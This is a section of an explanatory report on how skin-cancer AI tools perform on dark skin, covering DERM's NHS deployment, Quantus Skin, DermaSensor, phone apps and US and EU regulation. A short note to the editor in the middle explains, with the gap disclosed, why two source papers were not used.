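The AI has to be right more than 62% of the time to help. If it were right on 85% of light-skin images and 70% of dark-skin images, and people responded to it in the same way on both, their accuracy would rise by 7.9 points on light skin and 2.8 points on dark skin. The AI would widen the accuracy gap between light and dark skin among the people least able to notice its mistakes.

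The primary care doctors in Xu's study kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong and did best when it gave a prediction without an explanation. Medical students were more easily misled. Doctors deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if a language model explained it. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's should therefore protect them from some of its errors. It might not help general practitioners diagnose disease on dark skin, because their difficulty in Groh's experiment may have been recognising good advice.

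AI explanations can also raise specialists' average accuracy while lowering it for some of them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% when the AI also explained its predictions. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

The largest recent trial with the public compared an AI app with ordinary web search among 2,345 randomly assigned Americans who had recently looked for information about a skin problem. Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) reports that the app was associated with more accurate naming of conditions, but only modestly better decisions about what to do next. The gains were greater when the app's suggestions agreed with those of dermatologists.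 The trial did not account for skin tone (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), so differences in benefit between light and dark skin could have gone unnoticed.

Measuring a change in a gap takes more data than measuring the gap itself, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four accuracies, those for light and dark skin with and without AI help. If AI help raised doctors' accuracy from 19% to 47% on light skin and from 15% to 39% on dark skin, the gap would double from 4 points to 8. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, a study that used different cases with and without help would need about 3,800 judgements for each accuracy, or roughly 15,000 in all. It would need still more if many doctors judged the same images. Recording each doctor's answer to the same case before and after the AI's advice would be more efficient, and would also show which correct suggestions the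 doctor rejected.

---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use the Groh et al. (2024) paper (S2) or the Xu et al. preprint (S1). According to the researcher's notes, the nature.com versions were refused as "not to be used" and were not to be sought elsewhere, and there is no evidence that anyone cleared the S1 and S2 copies. I therefore took the figures for both studies from news accounts and the Ding review, not from the papers as you asked, and the size of the change in the general practitioners' gap is missing. If the refusal does not cover the articles, the section should be revised using the papers.

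## DERM in the National Health Service

In Groh's and Xu's experiments, a person always made the final decision. But hospitals in England now use a program called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) to discharge people with suspected skin cancer before any dermatologist has looked at the lesion. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and devices for the National Health Service (NHS), conditionally recommended DERM for three years and asked for a clinician to review lesions on black or brown skin. In the patients studied so far, DERM has found about as many cancers as dermatologists do, but very few of those patients had dark skin.

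### From photograph to discharge

UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), about 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of these lead to a cancer diagnosis. The NHS aims to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that 120,000 of the more than 650,000 people referred urgently in 2023/24 waited longer. Skin Analytics, a London company, built DERM to take over some of the sorting of these referrals.

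A healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer takes pictures of the lesion with a smartphone, usually through a dermoscopic lens. DERM rejects images that are too dark or blurred or don't show skin. It has a separate threshold for each diagnosis, and if a lesion passes more than one, DERM returns the most serious diagnosis. The standard thresholds aim for a sensitivity of 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma and two precancerous conditions (Skin Analytics, *Instructions for Use*, 2026). DERM uses only the images, not the patient's age or the position of the lesion.

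If the result is a cancer or a precancerous condition, an NHS dermatologist reviews the pictures and decides what to do. If it is benign, the hospital can take the patient off the urgent pathway and send advice to keep watching the lesion and come back if it changes. NHS England estimates that hospitals using DERM could discharge around 30% of cases this way.

### The evidence before NICE

NICE's committee considered two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists. In DERM-003 the dermatologists saw patients in person, and in DERM-005 they worked from images, which is called teledermatology. These are the results for detecting cancer, with 95% confidence intervals:

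| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DERM-003: DERM | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 45.0% (39.5–50.6) |
| DERM-003: dermatologists in person | 93.8% (90.0–96.3) | 77.4% (72.4–81.8) |
| DERM-005: DERM | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 73.3% (69.9–76.4) |
| DERM-005: teledermatology | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 71.9% (68.4–75.1) |

In DERM-003, DERM was about as sensitive as the dermatologists but flagged far more harmless lesions. The committee was concerned about bias because the study treated a single dermatologist's diagnosis as correct for lesions without a biopsy.

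DERM-005 had 67 biopsy-confirmed cancers by Skin Analytics' count, so the two sensitivities correspond to 63 and 65 detected cancers. Treating them as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from 10 percentage points worse for DERM to 4 points better. NICE acknowledged that neither study had tested for equivalence, but it found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive and noted that the confidence intervals overlapped. With so few cancers, the intervals could easily overlap even if DERM missed noticeably more.

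The committee also had much larger data sets from hospitals already using DERM. Between April 2020 and November 2023, DERM assessed 85,955 lesions from 72,390 people. Only 27,747 of these lesions, just under a third, had been assessed by a recent version of DERM and had an outcome that could be used to calculate sensitivity. The company's sensitivity figures for automated use were 97% for all cancers and 95% for melanoma. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported sensitivities of 96–100% for cancer at two hospitals, based on 8,571 lesions.

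A pooled analysis of three trials found a lower sensitivity for melanoma, 87.2% (80.6–92.8). It may have counted a melanoma as detected only if DERM labelled it as melanoma, although one labelled as another cancer would still have reached a dermatologist. The choice of dermoscopic lens may also have lowered the result. In one of the three trials, DERM's sensitivity for cancer was 97.5% with one lens and 93.4% with another, and the pooled analysis used images from the second.

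Hardly any of the trial evidence concerns dark skin. None of the 572 patients in DERM-003 had black skin. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) reports on DERM-005, in which about seven of the 700 patients (1%) had black skin. Quite possibly none of the 67 cancers was on black skin.

### What zero missed cancers can show

NICE's outside reviewers noted that DERM had missed no cancers on skin types V and VI in the company's recent data. NICE took this as a sign that DERM is as accurate on black or brown skin as on white skin, but stressed that there was little data.

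A simple calculation shows how much the size of the sample matters. If DERM misses a share p of cancers on dark skin, the chance that it misses none of n cancers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound for p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. For small samples it is slightly too high, so the table uses the exact formula:

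| Cancers assessed, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

This is a one-sided bound. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which changes the 3 in the formula to 3.7. Skin Analytics reports a two-sided interval for DERM+, a version with two possible outputs. DERM+ flagged all 11 melanomas in a trial, but the lower end of the interval for its sensitivity was 71.5%.

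Skin Analytics states on its page about equality of access that DERM has correctly identified every melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma it has assessed on skin types V and VI since 2020. Neither that page nor NICE's guidance gives the number of cancers on these skin types.

Later monitoring data can be used to estimate roughly how many cancers on dark skin were in NICE's evidence. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics, reports 9,643 of the three main skin cancers among 90,236 lesions with known outcomes, or 10.7%. At the same rate, the 27,747 lesions in NICE's evidence would include about 3,000 cancers. Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people, which would mean at most 15 of the 3,000. DERM's patients may be more diverse than average,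 since Skin Analytics records skin type V or VI in 6–8% of cases, while Black, Asian and mixed ethnic groups make up 4.5% of patients on the urgent pathway nationally. Even if the true number were 30, DERM could be missing up to 10% of cancers on dark skin, or up to 18% if it were 15, compared with 3% overall.

A record of no misses is still some evidence in DERM's favour. If DERM missed 3% of cancers on dark skin, the chance of no misses among 15 would be 63%. At a miss rate of 10%, the chance would be 21%. If DERM missed cancers as often as DeepDerm did in the Stanford audit, where it missed 37 of 48 on dark skin, at least one of the 15 would almost certainly have been recorded as a miss, provided that somebody found the missed cancers.

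More data would narrow the estimate of DERM's miss rate on dark skin sooner for all cancers combined than for melanoma. If 0.5% of the 9,643 later cancers were on dark skin, there would be about 48, enough to lower the upper bound on the miss rate to 6% if DERM missed none. The same share of the 1,889 melanomas is only about nine, which would give an upper bound of 28% if DERM missed none. The number of melanomas on dark skin could be even lower, because NICE reports that melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma are 20 to 30 times more likely in White people.

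### Palms, soles and nails

Skin Analytics tells clinics not to use DERM on the palms or soles, under the nails, in the eyes or on mucous membranes. It also excludes ulcerated lesions and those obscured by hair, tattoos or scars. In hospitals using DERM, about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible.

The rule about palms, soles and nails affects patients with dark skin much more than those with light skin. In the US figures given earlier, acral melanomas make up about a third of melanomas in Black patients and 1% in non-Hispanic White patients. If British patients are similar, DERM's sensitivity figures apply to almost all melanomas in White patients but at most about two thirds of those in Black patients. Making DERM more accurate on eligible lesions would not help with the melanomas the rule excludes.

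Excluding these lesions is safer than assessing them without good evidence. Patients with excluded lesions typically go straight to a dermatologist, so they get an expert's opinion but not a quick answer from DERM. They may still benefit if DERM frees appointments by discharging other patients.

To enforce the exclusion, staff or the clinic's own software have to keep pictures of excluded parts of the body, such as the soles, from reaching DERM. DERM doesn't use the position of a lesion, and the image checks that Skin Analytics describes look for the wrong type of picture, poor lighting and blur. The exclusion also means that routine use produces no evidence about how DERM would perform on these parts of the body.

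Rare cancers are another gap. Skin Analytics warns that DERM does not screen for cancers outside its list, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer. DERM may still flag a rare cancer if it looks like a listed one. Skin Analytics includes rare cancers in the overall sensitivity of 98.1% for version 5 of DERM, but gives no separate figure for them. Most of the cancers on dark skin in the Stanford audit were uncommon, although that collection is not typical of an urgent referral clinic.

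### How NICE came to recommend DERM

In its 2024 draft guidance, NICE called for more research before the NHS used DERM. Supporters replied that waiting would also harm patients. In comments published in NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document*, Skin Analytics wrote that one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are on non-urgent pathways, and that the resulting delays disproportionately affect older, Black and Asian patients. NHS England wanted a controlled introduction because there were too few dermatologists for the number of referrals. A University of Birmingham research team agreed that DERM needed more evidence, but argued that collecting it should continue after deployment, particularly for darker skin.

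The argument about delay is weaker because NICE assessed DERM only for patients who already have an urgent referral. If a general practitioner puts a Black patient with melanoma on the routine list, DERM never analyses the lesion, and the patient benefits only if that list gets shorter. Skin Analytics also proposes using DERM before referral, which might prevent some of these mistakes, but NICE did not assess that use.

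After formal objections to the guidance, a panel concluded that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, and that following it would have led to a recommendation for use. The panel listed missed cancers and false alarms on black or brown skin among the possible risks, but noted that hospitals had ways to reduce them. The decision concerned how the committee had weighed the existing evidence, not new results on dark skin.

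The final guidance lets hospitals use DERM for three years while Skin Analytics collects more evidence. During that time, a healthcare professional should review the lesions of people with black or brown skin, and DERM's performance needs regular monitoring.

### Views on the extra review

The British Association of Dermatologists raised concerns about AI-led decisions in a December 2022 letter. In its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter*, Skin Analytics took the letter to be clearly directed at the company and disputed parts of it as potentially misleading.

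NHS England supports the extra review, although it says DERM has so far performed similarly on black or brown skin and in the wider population. For other patients, it suggests that hospitals first have a dermatologist check DERM's results (a "second read"), then move to autonomous use once staff are confident in how they are using it.

Skin Analytics gives the safeguard less weight. In *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, the company describes NICE's measures as "guidance only", which hospitals can consider locally. It also points out that DERM's regulatory approval covers autonomous discharge for all skin types. Yet in its instructions, the company advises caution on types V and VI without explaining how to exercise it when no clinician sees the result.

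The company's platform can automatically send patients with skin type V or VI to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them. Skin Analytics estimates that this affects 2–4% of patients. These reviews would cost a hospital with 10,000 referrals a year only £3,400 to £6,800, based on the £17 that the company charged in 2025 for a review by its own dermatologists.

A second read will not catch every cancer that DERM misses, though. NICE's outside reviewers estimated that it could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would mean catching about three of every five missed cancers. Dermatologists may catch a smaller share on dark skin, where they flagged 19 of 48 cancers (40%) from photographs alone in the Stanford audit. If DERM missed 10% of cancers on dark skin and reviewers caught 40% of those, 6% would still go undetected.

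### The 2026 update and rollout

NICE revised its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) in March 2026. It no longer considers a comparison of DERM's accuracy with teledermatology essential, but it still considers evidence of DERM's accuracy on black or brown skin essential, and rated the current evidence as limited. The committee cannot recommend DERM for routine use until Skin Analytics fills this evidence gap.

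The plan does not specify how many cancers would be enough. To show with 95% confidence that DERM meets its 95% target on dark skin, Skin Analytics would need 59 cancers with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

The update also defines black or brown skin as Fitzpatrick types V and VI. This excludes type IV, although many people with type IV skin would call it brown. Skin Analytics says DERM was tested mostly on types I to IV, while NICE says the evidence is mainly on types I to III. In DERM-003, 96.9% of the patients had types I to III, so at most 18 had type IV. A hospital that follows the guidance can discharge someone with type IV skin without a review, even though the trials included few such patients.

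The safeguard also depends on clinics recording skin type correctly. A patient with type V skin who is recorded as type IV could miss the review. Clinical experts had advised NICE that studies should measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer instead of the Fitzpatrick scale. NICE revised its passage on measuring skin tone in March 2026 after feedback on clinical practice (NICE's *Update information*). The evidence plan accepts Fitzpatrick type or another validated scale.

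Seven months later, a much larger rollout began. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England, which run the region's hospitals, were to start using DERM from that autumn. The rollout covers 9 million people and lasts three years, so it should continue for more than a year after NICE's evidence period ends in May 2028. Another 25 trusts in England already used DERM.

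### Finding cancers among discharged patients

Suppose DERM assesses 10,000 lesions, of which 600 are cancers, in line with the 6% rate on the urgent pathway. With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 73%, it clears 18 cancers and 6,862 harmless lesions. If nobody examines the cleared lesions again, the hospital cannot tell the 18 cancers from the rest.

In the monitoring data that McLauchlan and colleagues report, a dermatologist gave every lesion a second read. This makes missed cancers much easier to find but does not catch them all. When a lesion was not biopsied, the dermatologist's benign diagnosis was accepted as correct, so a cancer that both DERM and the dermatologist missed would count as a correct result. Another 22.5% of the lesions, about 26,000, had no known outcome.

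In a government-commissioned evaluation at four NHS sites (NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*), dermatologists doing the second read overturned 754 of DERM's proposed discharges, or 36%. Seven of these lesions turned out to be cancers, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas. That is about one cancer in every 300 proposed discharges. The evaluators also looked for patients who came back within six months and found no sign that the second readers had wrongly discharged anyone. But six months is a short time for a slow-growing cancer, and patients given the all-clear may wait longer before seeking help.

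Once a hospital stops the second read, it may detect fewer of DERM's mistakes, and DERM's measured sensitivity may rise as a result. If DERM flags 970 of 1,000 cancers and only ten of the 30 missed ones later come to light, its sensitivity appears to be:

970 / (970 + 10) = 99%

The true figure is 97%. This is an example of verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects whether anyone checks the diagnosis. Because patients with skin types V and VI should still get a review, reviewers would be more likely to find DERM's misses on dark skin than on light skin. DERM could then look worse on dark skin even if it performed equally well on both.

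Without a second read, a missed cancer may be found when the patient returns to a general practitioner. Staff can report it to Skin Analytics or through the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's system for reporting harm from medicines and devices, but only if someone connects the cancer with the earlier discharge. Researchers could look for missed cancers more systematically by matching everyone DERM discharged against the national cancer registry, which NICE names as a possible data source. They would still have to establish whether each cancer was the lesion in the original picture, and they would need a reliable record of each patient's skin type.

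A single hospital could not detect a problem with DERM on dark skin. If a hospital saw 600 cancers a year and 0.5% were in Black and Asian patients, it would see three such cases. DERM would miss one about every 11 years at a miss rate of 3%, and about every three years at 10%. Telling those rates apart requires data from many hospitals. NHS England asks trusts to collect data together with Skin Analytics, but the company tells trusts that it is responsible for generating evidence and that individual sites need not take part unless they agree to.

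### Published results by skin type

Skin Analytics publishes more about DERM's performance in use than many companies do about their products. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* compares results from December 2023 to November 2025 with the company's targets. The confidence intervals come from McLauchlan and colleagues:

| | Cancers | Target sensitivity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
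| Melanoma | 1,889 | 95% | 96.9% (96.1–97.6) |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 95% | 98.1% (97.5–98.6) |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 90% | 97.9% (97.5–98.2) |

These are precise estimates for DERM's patients as a whole, but neither publication breaks them down by skin type. The company's performance page gives the title of a study of DERM on darker skin tones, but not its results. The evaluation at four NHS sites found similar sensitivities across skin types in an exploratory analysis, which it recommended repeating with more data.

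Stanciuc also cites a company figure of 99.5% for DERM's negative predictive value, the share of lesions it clears that are free of cancer. This value depends heavily on how common cancer is. If one in 200 lesions on dark skin were a cancer, a program that cleared every lesion would also have a value of 99.5%. Monitoring by skin type therefore has to report sensitivity and the number of cancers used to calculate it.

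Results for DERM also have to be separated by version. The claim that DERM has missed no cancers on skin types V and VI goes back to 2020, and Skin Analytics has changed the program several times since then. Version 5 can work from ordinary photographs without a dermoscopic image. Results from an older version may not apply to a newer one. If DERM missed none of 30 cancers on dark skin, and those cancers were spread evenly over three versions, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 26% for each version, compared with 10% for all 30 cancers together.

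## Quantus Skin, DermaSensor and phone apps

Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists before it reached patients, and NICE approved it with a condition about black and brown skin. Other products have had very different amounts of testing. The Basque health service has been introducing a program called Quantus Skin, whose published results fall short of the requirements in the service's contract and come entirely from white patients. US regulators cleared DermaSensor, a handheld light probe, after a trial of 1,005 people that included 12 melanomas or severely atypical moles on darker skin. Anyone with a phone can download apps that have had no regulatory review in the United States.

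### Quantus Skin in the Basque Country

Quantus Skin is a web-based program that estimates the probability of melanoma from a dermoscopic image. In 2022 Osakidetza, the public health service of the Basque Country in Spain, awarded the program's maker, Transmural Biotech, a €1.6 million contract for medical imaging AI. Under the plan, general practitioners would send pictures of suspicious lesions to hospital dermatologists along with the program's estimate, to help them decide whom to see first. *Mole or cancer?*, an investigation that the Spanish news organisation Civio first published in June 2025, found that the contract required a sensitivity and specificity of at least 85%. The program's published sensitivity is 69.1% and its published specificity is 80.2%.

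Those figures come from *Efficacy of a Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Network System for Melanoma Diagnosis* (Martin-Gonzalez, Azcarraga and colleagues, 2022), which tested the program on 232 images from a Madrid hospital, 55 of melanomas and 177 of moles. It missed 17 of the melanomas, or nearly one in three. The 95% interval for its sensitivity is 56% to 80%, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The program's accuracy was 77.6%, while one that labelled every lesion a mole would have scored 76.3%.

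The team considered two decision thresholds:

| Threshold | Melanomas flagged | Moles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 67.33% | 38 of 55 (69%) | 35 of 177 (20%) |
| 53.51% | 43 of 55 (78%) | 42 of 177 (24%) |

The lower threshold would have caught five more melanomas but raised seven more false alarms. Martin-Gonzalez and colleagues preferred the higher one to keep harmless moles out of overcrowded dermatology clinics. Melanomas are much rarer in general practice than in this table, which makes the lower threshold less attractive there. If one lesion in 100 were a melanoma, the lower threshold would produce about 43 extra false alarms for each extra melanoma caught.

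The dermatologists Civio consulted still thought the team had its priorities backwards. Josep Malvehy, who directs the skin cancer unit at Barcelona's Hospital Clínic, said he would expect a sensitivity of at least 92–94%. Rosa Taberner, a dermatologist in Mallorca, argued that a screening tool should accept more false alarms to avoid missing cancers.

No threshold could have met the contract's requirements on these images. The team reports that the highest sensitivity with a specificity above 80% was 69.1%, so sensitivity could not have been higher at a specificity of 85%. The team also chose both thresholds using the test images, which tends to make results look better than they would on new patients.

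### Who was missing from the Quantus Skin study

Transmural Biotech first trained Quantus Skin on 37,688 images from the ISIC archive (Civio puts the number at just over 56,000). Most of the archive's patients have light skin. The hospital's training and test images came from 513 patients, all of whom were white. Martin-Gonzalez and colleagues name the lack of any analysis by skin colour as one of their study's main limitations.

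The team then retrained the program on 339 images from the Madrid hospital. It caught 38 of the 55 melanomas, up from 36. The paper presents this as evidence for training on local images, but a difference of two melanomas could easily be chance. The added images also came from white patients, so they could not have filled the gap in skin tone.

The study had other gaps that matter in general practice. It left out melanomas without pigment and those under the nails or on mucous membranes. All the harmless lesions were moles, whereas general practitioners also see seborrheic keratoses, warts and many other growths. The paper recommends training on more kinds of harmless lesion, but still concludes that health services should introduce the program in primary care.

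### How the company and the health service replied

David Fernández Rodríguez, the chief executive of Transmural Biotech, told Civio the program had worked much worse in the Madrid study because the images did not follow its instructions. He said reliability improved once the images were properly cropped, and that primary care doctors in the Basque trials also lacked training in taking pictures. But dermatologists had supplied the Madrid images. If they had trouble producing suitable pictures, general practitioners will probably have more, so his explanation gives little reassurance about the Basque plan.

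Fernández Rodríguez confirmed that the training images showed "Caucasian males and females". Asked about other patients, he said he was providing a tool with its limitations and that Osakidetza was the one using it. The Basque government's public catalogue of algorithms lists the program as needing no measures to promote equality. At the beginning of 2025, more than 60,000 people from North and sub-Saharan Africa and nearly 164,000 from Latin America lived in the region. Few darker-skinned residents will ever have a melanoma, but the health service has no published evidence of how the program would perform on those who do.

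Osakidetza said in February 2025 that the program had passed validation and that integration had begun. It later told Civio that it was still testing the program and would decide based on the results. It did not explain why the published figures were below the contract's minimum.

### How DermaSensor works

DermaSensor uses scattered light rather than photographs. A doctor places the tip of a probe on the lesion, a lamp sends white light into the skin, and an optical fibre collects the light that scatters back. The device measures the intensity of this light at different wavelengths, a technique called elastic scattering spectroscopy. An algorithm then compares the resulting curve with curves from lesions with known diagnoses. The result is either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", with a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the lesion resembles a cancer.

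This avoids problems with focus and camera colours, but not gaps in the training data. Melanin absorbs visible light, so the patient's skin tone can affect the curve. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery* reproduces the decision summary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of the 700 people in the training data with a recorded skin type, eight had type V skin and three had type VI. Another 367 people had no recorded skin type.

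The FDA authorised DermaSensor on 12 January 2024 for doctors who are not dermatologists. They may use it only on lesions they already find suspicious, in patients aged 40 or over, to help decide whether to refer them. The device is not for use on palms, soles or the skin under nails, so, like DERM, it does not cover acral melanoma.

### The main DermaSensor trial

Thirty primary care doctors at 22 sites in the United States and Australia examined 1,579 suspicious lesions and scanned each one without seeing the result. They then biopsied every lesion, including those the device would have cleared. This avoided the verification bias that makes missed cancers hard to count in DERM's routine use. The trial classed 224 lesions as high-risk: 90 basal cell carcinomas, 86 squamous cell carcinomas, 29 melanomas and 19 severely atypical moles.

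| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DermaSensor | 95.5% (91.7–97.6) | 20.7% (18.5–23.1) |
| Primary care doctors | 83.0% (77.7–87.3) | 54.2% (50.7–57.6) |

DermaSensor flagged 1,074 of the 1,355 harmless lesions. One of the trial's goals was for sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 100%, which is a very low standard. A device that flagged 80% of lesions at random would total 100%, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 20%. DermaSensor's total was 116% and the doctors' was 137%.

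The device looks better when compared with the doctors at equal sensitivity. To catch 95.5% of the high-risk lesions, the doctors would have had to lower their threshold until their specificity was only 9.0%. The FDA accepted the many false alarms because a missed cancer is more dangerous than an unnecessary referral and the doctor makes the final decision.

DermaSensor's overall sensitivity depends mostly on carcinomas. It caught 98% of those but only 24 of the 29 melanomas (83%, interval 64–94%).

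It also gave inconsistent results when doctors scanned the same lesion twice. In a separate study of 64 lesions, agreement between scans was 95% for positive results but only 46% for negative ones. A doctor who gets "Monitor" could easily get "Investigate Further" on a second scan. For high-risk lesions, the scans agreed 97% of the time, so the inconsistency mainly affects harmless ones.

### Cancers on darker skin

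The study found 48 skin cancers in people with types IV to VI, according to OncoTherapy Network's *FDA Clears Non Invasive AI Device for Skin Cancer Detection*. The company says in DermaSensor's *Clinical Evidence Behind the First FDA Cleared AI-Enabled Device for Skin Cancer* that sensitivity and specificity were similar across all skin types. For the most dangerous lesions, the numbers are much smaller:

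| Skin type | Participants | Melanomas and severely atypical moles | Flagged by DermaSensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 99 | 10 | 10 |
| II | 278 | 12 | 11 |
| III | 352 | 14 | 11 |
| IV | 148 | 5 | 4 |
| V | 110 | 6 | 5 |
| VI | 18 | 1 | 1 |

DermaSensor flagged ten of the 12 lesions on skin types IV to VI, and the doctors had recognised eight. The FDA says this suggests a margin of safety, but the difference is only two lesions, and the 95% confidence interval for the device's sensitivity in this group runs from 55% to 95%.

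Even these figures may be weak evidence about dark skin. The trial defined skin types by how easily people burn and tan, and 128 participants had type V or VI. But 976 of the 1,005 participants were White and only seven were Black. Even if all 29 participants who were not White had type V or VI skin, the other 99 people in that group must have been White. Most of the "type V" group were therefore probably White people who tan easily. A count by Fitzpatrick type alone would make the trial look far more diverse than it was.

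The FDA also considered a study of how the device affects doctors' decisions. 77 primary care doctors looked at images of lesions and decided whether to refer each patient, then saw DermaSensor's result and decided again. Their overall sensitivity for melanoma rose from 68.8% to 75.4%. On type IV skin it fell from 72.7% to 57.8%, and on type V it rose from 45.5% to 48.1%. The study included only two melanomas on type IV skin, three on type V and none on type VI. A wrong "Monitor" result from the device on one of the two type IV melanomas would be enough to explain the fall.

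The summary nevertheless states that DermaSensor improved doctors' performance for skin types I to VI. The summary's table contradicts this for type IV and contains no evidence for type VI. As in Groh's experiment, adding more doctors could not have made up for having so few lesions.

Because of this uncertainty, the FDA added a warning that less data is available on melanoma in skin types IV to VI, and that doctors should base referrals of suspicious pigmented lesions in these patients mainly on their own clinical concern. The advice is sensible, but it makes the device least useful for the patients with whom doctors in Groh's experiment most needed help.

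### The follow-up study

The Hospitalist reports that the FDA also required the company to test DermaSensor after launch in groups that represent the US population, including those with few melanomas in the earlier studies. The *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, appears to be the company's response, although the entry does not mention the requirement. The company aims to recruit 396 people aged 40 or over with a lesion that might be melanoma. Primary care doctors will decide whether to biopsy the lesion, some with the device's result and some without it.

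The study began in October 2024 and was still recruiting when ClinicalTrialsFinder's *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study* listed it in 2026. BiotechHunter's page of the same title gives September 2027 as the expected end date, more than three and a half years after the device was authorised.

The entry sets no minimum number of participants with dark skin, and the study is probably too small to settle the question. In the FDA's analysis of melanoma in the main trial, 48 of 961 lesions were melanomas or severely atypical moles, and a quarter of those 48 were on skin types IV to VI. At the same rates, 396 people with one lesion each would have about 20 such lesions, five of them on types IV to VI. Even if DermaSensor caught all five, its true miss rate on these skin types could still be as high as 45%, by the bound used for DERM. The company could improve on this by recruiting at clinics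 with many dark-skinned patients.

### Ten phone apps

Quantus Skin and DermaSensor leave the decision to a doctor, but phone apps give their answer directly to a person who may have no other advice. On 1 December 2026, *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a Northwestern Medicine study that tested ten phone apps on 193 lesions. None reached both 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) reports that one app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas.

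Twenty melanomas are too few to rank good apps but enough to identify a very bad one. An app with a true sensitivity of 14% would miss all 20 about 5% of the time, so this app's sensitivity is unlikely to be higher than that. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who did not take part in the study, told ABC News that such apps can falsely reassure people or make them overly anxious.

The benchmark is demanding. DermaSensor would fail it on specificity, as would DERM on the results that NICE considered, and Quantus Skin would fail it on sensitivity. These products and the apps were tested on different lesions, so their figures cannot be used to rank them against each other. But a missed melanoma is more dangerous when an app tells the user that the lesion is harmless, because the user may never see a doctor.

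ABC News gives no results by skin type. Even if the study recorded skin type, 20 melanomas would be too few for useful comparisons. If four of them were on dark skin, an app that caught all four could still miss about half of melanomas on dark skin in general.

### What US rules require

In March 2026 the FDA set new conditions for software that helps specialists assess suspicious lesions. The order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 24 April and moved these devices out of the FDA's strictest class. A company can now bring one to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device and meets a list of requirements.

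Several of these concern coverage gaps. The company has to test the device on people who are representative of its intended patients in age, body site and skin type, and analyse its performance by subgroup. Sensitivity for the cancers most likely to spread has to be at least 90%, unless the company can justify a lower figure. The labelling has to give results for each clinically relevant subgroup, describe the patients in the training data and name any groups for whom the device may not work as expected. Quantus Skin's maker has published no results by skin type that would satisfy such a rule.

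However, the order sets no minimum number of cancers for each skin type, and the 90% target applies to all patients together. A device could miss half the melanomas on dark skin and still meet the target, because so few of the melanomas in a test would be on dark skin. The subgroup table would show the problem only if it included enough of those cases.

Outside advisers had told the FDA in 2022 that companies should study all skin types, with some flexibility for groups in which skin cancer is rare. Most also thought the agency needed more information before it could set adequate conditions for these devices. The FDA disagreed, but it added the subgroup requirements and a general duty to collect data after launch, which it can waive if the earlier evidence is strong enough. It expects companies to finish recruiting for post-launch studies within three years of agreeing on a plan.

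A company that wants to fill a gap by adding images to the training data will probably need a new clearance, since the FDA lists changes to training data among those that could affect safety. It can avoid this by getting the FDA to approve a plan for future changes.

The order covers only devices for doctors trained in diagnosing skin cancer. DermaSensor belongs to a separate class for other doctors, and Innolitics' *QZS · Software-Aided Adjunctive Diagnostic Device For Use By Physicians* lists no other product in that class. The order also does not cover triage, which DERM is used for in England, or phone apps for the public. The FDA stated in the order that it had never authorised such an app for assessing skin lesions.

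### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act treats medical software as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant to be used on, and to check the data for gaps and possible biases. Article 13 requires the instructions to state, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups.

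These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

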